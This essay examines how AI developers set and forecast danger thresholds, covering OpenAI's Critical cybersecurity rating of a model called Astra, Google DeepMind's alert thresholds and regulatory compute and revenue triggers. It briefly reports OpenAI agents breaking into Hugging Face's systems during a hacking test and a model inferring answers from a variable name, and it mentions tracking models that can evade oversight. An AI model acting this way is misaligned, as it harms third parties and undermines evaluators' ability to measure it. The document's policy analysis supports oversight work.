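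This is impressive, but it may not meet the definition, which refers to "many" well-defended systems, while the experts' trials covered a browser and an operating system. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, though OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened". A strict judge could have rated Astra High rather than Critical, so a forecast that some model would become Critical by September 2026 came true partly because OpenAI read its own definition cautiously.

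The rating is also some evidence against the worry that developers will deny crossing a threshold when admitting it is against their interests. OpenAI raised the possibility of a crossing while Astra was still in development, and had to pause some of its work as a result. But it had recently had an embarrassing security incident, which would have made a denial harder to defend.

### One model, three ratings

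OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. The abilities behind these ratings improved unevenly. Astra solved two and a half times as many of Irregular's challenges as Sol did, but its score for predicting which altered virus shells would assemble properly was almost the same, at 0.528 compared with Sol's 0.529. Some other biology scores improved and some fell. A forecaster who assumed that all the dangers rise together would have been wrong about these two models.

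The biology rating was less certain than the hacking rating. OpenAI used four tests of practical laboratory knowledge and set a threshold for each, based on how well experts did.

| Test | OpenAI's line | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that people usually gain by experience | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
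| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, so a low score may mean that a model can't answer or that it refuses to. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate. On the third test, that choice alone moves Astra from well below the line to well above it. OpenAI thinks two of the three tests that Astra passed may now be too easy to be informative. It treats the model as High to be safe, and says that studies of people doing real laboratory work might change that decision.

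The tests for the Critical threshold in biology are newer and less reliable. OpenAI admits that it is hard to know where to set the cutoffs for most of them, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It also retired an older test after finding that some versions of the model had inferred from a variable's name that only one answer was right. Astra fell short on all four current tests, so its rating does not depend on the exact cutoffs, though a later model's rating may.

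### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets separate thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for different dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and AI research. These thresholds are unrelated to the company's Levels of AGI.

A model reaches the threshold for cyberattacks if it helps attackers enough to add to the expected harm "at severe scale". The process from that definition to a decision has several steps:

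1. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations". It tries to give the model the tools and computing power that real attackers might use.
2. It compares the evidence with an alert threshold, which it sets below the Critical Capability Level. The alert should go off if a model might reach the level before the next full assessment.
3. After an alert, staff assess how close the model is, with outside experts if needed, and plan a response. If they find that the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable, they may reset the alert.
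4. If the model has reached the level, the company needs a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases the model to outsiders. It also recommends security strong enough to address insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

The framework describes this process but does not apply it to a named model. Astra would probably pass Google DeepMind's threshold easily, and Sol might too, because the threshold requires a model to help attackers but does not require it to work alone against many well-defended systems. "Critical" is therefore less demanding at Google DeepMind than at OpenAI, and a forecaster who treated reaching the two thresholds as the same event could be wrong by a generation of models.

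Google DeepMind and OpenAI both use baselines that stay fixed as AI improves, unlike a baseline of people who may use AI. Google DeepMind measures the harm its models might add against a world without generative AI. In its framework for regulators, OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices making weapons with the help they could get from tools available in 2021.

Google DeepMind has also added lower thresholds, a year after OpenAI removed its own. Since April 2026, its Tracked Capability Levels have covered weapons that could do significant but not severe harm, and models able to evade oversight well enough that they might undermine human control. An independent review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, supports the addition but criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

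After a model crosses a threshold, both OpenAI and Google DeepMind may accept its release more readily if rivals' public models are as capable and have weaker protections. Predicting what safeguards a model will have therefore requires knowing what competitors have released, as well as which thresholds the model has crossed.

### How much warning do the thresholds give?

An alert threshold depends on a short-range forecast. Suppose a Critical Capability Level corresponds to a score of 80 on some test, the best models gain 3 points a month, and the next full assessment is four months away. The alert should go off at 68. If progress doubles to 6 points a month, a model just under 68 could reach 80 in about two months, before the next assessment, so the alert would have to go off at 56. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or move its alerts if progress makes the gap too small.

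Such a forecast is much easier than predicting when general AI will arrive, because it covers only a few months of progress on one ability. It still fails if progress speeds up and nobody notices in time. A model reaches one of the thresholds for AI research only once it "has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially. By then the speedup has already happened, so the company depends entirely on its alert for advance notice.

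OpenAI got little warning about Astra. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and about six months later Astra was possibly Critical. Safeguards for a Critical model are supposed to apply during development, but by August OpenAI's staff were already working with Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that many Astra projects were still on hold on August 18 because they did not meet the new security requirements. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) had pointed out that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

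The worst event of that summer also happened below the Critical threshold. During a hacking test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had rated no other model Critical. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks because of what its agents had done. A correct forecast of when the first Critical model would arrive would not have predicted that pause.

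A developer can avoid some forecasting by assuming that its next model will cross the threshold. In December 2025, Coulton (2025, *OpenAI*) reported that OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a High risk, about two months before it first treated one as High in cybersecurity. As with Anthropic's ASL-3, whether this approach is practical depends on what the safeguards cost. OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covers, which is a large expense if the model turns out to be harmless.

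### Forecasts for European regulators

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the code's safety chapter requires developers to define measurable risk tiers in advance, based on what models can do. Developers choose how much risk is acceptable, but because they choose in advance, they can't simply relax the standard when they want to release a particular model.

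The chapter also requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and they must explain their assumptions. This is a better forecasting question than "when will AGI arrive?" because it concerns one company, one danger and a tier that the company has already described.

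OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's public summary for the EU and California. It has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The top cyber tier uses almost the same words as the Critical threshold. The first tier is for models that add little to what attackers can already find or do, so OpenAI has in effect given regulators one of the lower levels it removed from its own policy.

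The tier descriptions include no dates. OpenAI may have given its estimates in the full version, which goes to regulators, but outsiders can't check estimates they haven't seen. Ten weeks after publishing the summary, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. A public estimate from May would have shown whether the company expected this.

Even a published estimate would have a weakness, because the developer that makes the forecast also decides whether it has come true. OpenAI calls that decision a holistic judgment. OpenAI and Anthropic (with ASL-3) have both treated models as having crossed a threshold when they could not rule it out, so a developer may declare a crossing months before a model has the ability.

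The tiers can also run out. Astra fits the description of the top cyber tier, so OpenAI has no higher tier whose date it could estimate, although hacking ability will presumably keep improving. OpenAI wrote in August that it needed an approach beyond its current Preparedness Framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, says the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices. Separate thresholds, like a general ladder, can therefore leave forecasters with no further threshold to predict once a model passes the last one.

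### Counting computing power and money

Some laws set thresholds by training compute or revenue rather than by judgments about ability. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts its heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also uses a $500 million revenue threshold.

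These triggers solve both remaining problems with capability thresholds. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, and it knows its own revenue, so nobody has to test the model for dangerous knowledge or decide whether a browser was properly hardened.

The usual objection is that computing power and revenue are poor measures of danger. Better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less computing. If efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need a ninth as many in two years, putting it well below the threshold even though it is just as dangerous. A small company with little revenue could also release a dangerous model for anyone to download.

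Training is also only part of the computing that matters. In the trial against the browser, Astra worked for more than a day and could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants, none of which counts toward the training total. A count of operations also doesn't show whether a model has become much better at hacking or better at biology.

The objection is strongest if people treat 10²⁶ operations as a measure of danger. SB 53 uses this compute threshold mainly to decide which developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and those developers then set their own capability thresholds. If the compute threshold covers a harmless model, its developer has some extra paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is worse, so lawmakers will have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve or find another way to cover smaller models.

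Forecasters have a similar choice between predicting computing power and predicting capabilities. They can predict fairly well when someone will train a model with ten times the computing power used for today's largest, because companies order chips and build data centers years ahead. But two people who agree on that date may still disagree about whether the model will be able to hack into a bank.
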